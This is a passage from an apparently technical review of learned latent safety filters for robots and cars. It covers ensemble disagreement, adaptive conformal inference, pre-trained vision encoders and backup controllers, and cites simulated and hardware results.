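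The missing commands made the simulated car's filter too cautious, but a lack of recorded failures can make a filter miss danger. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this with a car whose world model was trained without recordings of one dangerous area. When the model simulated the car entering that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would not intervene when it should.

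Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar transitions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent vector, each with its own mean and spread. The disagreement $D$ is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If the future is noisy but all the networks predict the same wide range, $D$ is zero. If they make confident but different predictions, $D$ is high. The new margin is

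$$\tilde l = \min\big(l(z),\ \kappa(D_{\max} - D)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. It becomes negative when the system is in a known failure or when $D$ exceeds the limit $D_{\max}$. The recursion for $V$ then steers the system away from both. This is more than an anomaly alarm, because the filter can act before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $D_{\max}$ using conformal prediction on familiar runs. This limits how often familiar transitions count as unfamiliar, but not how often the method misses hazards.

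In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while the top block stayed on the stack. The results cover 1,000 random starts:

| | No filter | LatentSafe | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Succeeded | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Filter active | 0% | 7.2% | 37.7% |

Adding disagreement prevented a third of LatentSafe's failures, but the filter was active about five times as often. The researchers also replayed 50 recorded action sequences on a real Jenga tower, all of which had previously brought it down. The tower collapsed less often with disagreement added than with LatentSafe.

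### Learning from wrong predictions while running

Networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal (2026) show this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery region as it did in training. The disagreement between the networks stayed below its limit until the car crashed.

The same slip would make the filter fail in the worked example. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the filter lets the car hold once because it predicts that the car will then be 0.4 m from the edge, where the value is 0.1. On a slippery surface the car moves 0.9 m instead of 0.6 m and ends up only 0.1 m from the edge. Even if it then steers back, the next step takes it 0.35 m off the track.

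After every step, Cao and Bansal measure the world model's prediction error as the distance between the latent vector it predicted and the one the encoder gets from the new image. The filter then uses the lowest value of $V$ among all latent vectors within a radius $q$ of the next prediction. In the example, a radius that covers an error of 0.3 m would include a car position 0.1 m from the edge, where $V$ is −0.2, so the filter would steer back one step earlier.

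Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. Ordinary conformal prediction needs new cases to resemble the calibration cases, which fails when the surface changes. The adaptive version ranks the errors seen so far and picks the one that a share $\alpha_t$ of them exceed. It then adjusts this share after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the settings in the arm experiments, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and widens later sets, while each hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore balances four hits, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 20%. A cap on the radius, calibrated on earlier runs, stops the filter from considering absurd latent vectors.

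The guarantee is weak over short runs. For the simulated arm, it is that, with 95% probability, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction $0.3 + 17/T$ of the $T$ steps in a run. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. The guarantee also limits errors in the latent vector, not collisions, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter's recovery actions can break this assumption.

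*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes an earlier method that adapts the switching threshold instead. The method raises the threshold when the value predicted for a command turns out higher than the value recalculated from the next observation. In a simulated driving task, this reduced unsafe steps per 1,000 from 140 with a fixed threshold to between 20 and 54, depending on the settings. However, a step counted as unsafe if the learned value was negative, so the test relied on the filter's own estimate of safety. The car also reached only about one goal per run with either threshold, compared with almost six when no filter was used.

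In the slippery region, the signal used by Huriot and colleagues stayed at zero for several steps. It compares two values from the same inaccurate world model, so they can match even when the car doesn't move as the model predicts.

Cao and Bansal compared all these filters on a simulated arm that must place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary model errors, their own filter had the fewest failures. When they delayed the images or changed the model's time step, the disagreement filter had fewer failures than theirs, but it often stalled before finishing the task.

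The hardware test replayed recorded movements in 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were ten steps old, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing throws as the paper's filter. The replays make the comparison fair because every filter faces the same proposed movements, but a live controller would react after an intervention and might repeat its mistake. Searching for the lowest value raised computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits the arm's rate of 15 commands per second.

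Measured error and disagreement detect different problems. The slippery patch looks normal, so only the error reveals it, and only after the car has begun to slip. Disagreement between the networks can give a warning before the first mistake if the situation looks unlike their training data.

### Do pre-trained vision encoders help?

Training an encoder from scratch takes many recordings, so an encoder already trained on millions of ordinary pictures is attractive. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five such encoders in filters for three simulated tasks. They either froze the encoder or fine-tuned it, meaning its weights kept changing while the filter learned $V$.

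The table shows the average number of steps per episode spent in a failure state for DINO-CLS, an encoder that summarises each picture in one short vector. Success rates are in brackets.

| Task | No filter | Frozen DINO-CLS | Fine-tuned DINO-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl | 4.98 (36%) | 1.28 (34%) | 0.42 (44%) |
| Car with two obstacles | 8.18 (98%) | 4.96 (98%) | 0.60 (98%) |
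| Car among random hazards | 61.06 (100%) | 48.62 (44%) | 30.68 (26%) |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across encoders and tasks. On the car with two obstacles, four of the six filters with frozen encoders led to more violations than using no filter.

An encoder that worked well for classifying failures did not always produce a good filter. This makes sense because the classifier only has to recognise a collision, whereas $V$ also depends on distances and motion before the collision. Fine-tuning changes the latent vectors, so the old world model no longer fits them. Tabbara and colleagues therefore had to judge proposed commands with a learned value for each command instead of a forecast. The slowest filter took 19 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for many robots.

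### What a usable filter requires

A filter needs recordings of many commands in many situations, including some failures. Random movements and 150 spills are acceptable for an arm on a table, but random steering at racing speed is dangerous. Simulation can supply the dangerous recordings. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) used simulated motion to learn a safety value for small racing cars that takes more than 16,000 numbers as input. The filter then worked on unseen tracks and on a physical car. This approach requires a simulated car that moves like the real one, so it brings back some of the modelling that image-based control avoids.

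The backup must also work from the system's current state. Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup can bring the system from it to a set of safe resting states without a failure, and then keep it in that set. For a car, the set might contain every state in which the car is standing still on the track. A cart pole can't just stop, so its resting states would have to be nearly upright ones in which a trusted controller can balance the pole indefinitely. If the motion has no noise and the backup depends only on the state, switching to the backup from a recoverable state always keeps the system in recoverable states, so the system can fail only by accepting a bad command.

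Most learned backups have no such proof. The maximum in the recursion assumes the best possible command, but the learned backup may choose a worse one. Kim and colleagues describe an alternative in which the filter checks a fallback plan designed in advance, such as braking, and needs no learned value. This only tests whether that particular plan still works, which is what matters if the car can only brake.

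A filter can only avoid failures that its world model can predict and its latent vector can represent. Like a passive monitor, $V$ can't account for an obstacle that the encoder drops or a temperature that the camera can't record. Averaging over the outcomes of a noisy world model can also hide danger. If a command leads to values of 0.5 and −0.4 with equal probability, the average is 0.05, so a filter with $\varepsilon = 0$ accepts the command despite a 50% chance of failure.

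### From predictions to prevented failures

The passive studies never changed a command, so their scores don't show how many accidents a monitor would prevent. A correct warning may come too late for the car to avoid an accident, and a violation missed at 180 steps may still be avoidable when a later check catches it. The filter studies count what happened after an intervention. They show that a filter can prevent real spills and can serve several controllers without retraining.

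They also show problems that a missed-violation rate doesn't measure. A robot can stall, a car can miss most of its goals, and a bad filter can cause new violations by replacing safe commands with unsafe ones. Connecting a passive monitor to an emergency controller would carry the same risks, which the racing and cart-pole studies did not measure.

It is still unclear whether a safety value is a better trigger than a safety chance. A fair test would use the same car and backup controller throughout and vary only the rule for switching. One rule could switch when the safety chance is low, another when the safety value is low, and a third only when both are low, meaning that the present controller is likely to lead to danger and little time is left to recover.
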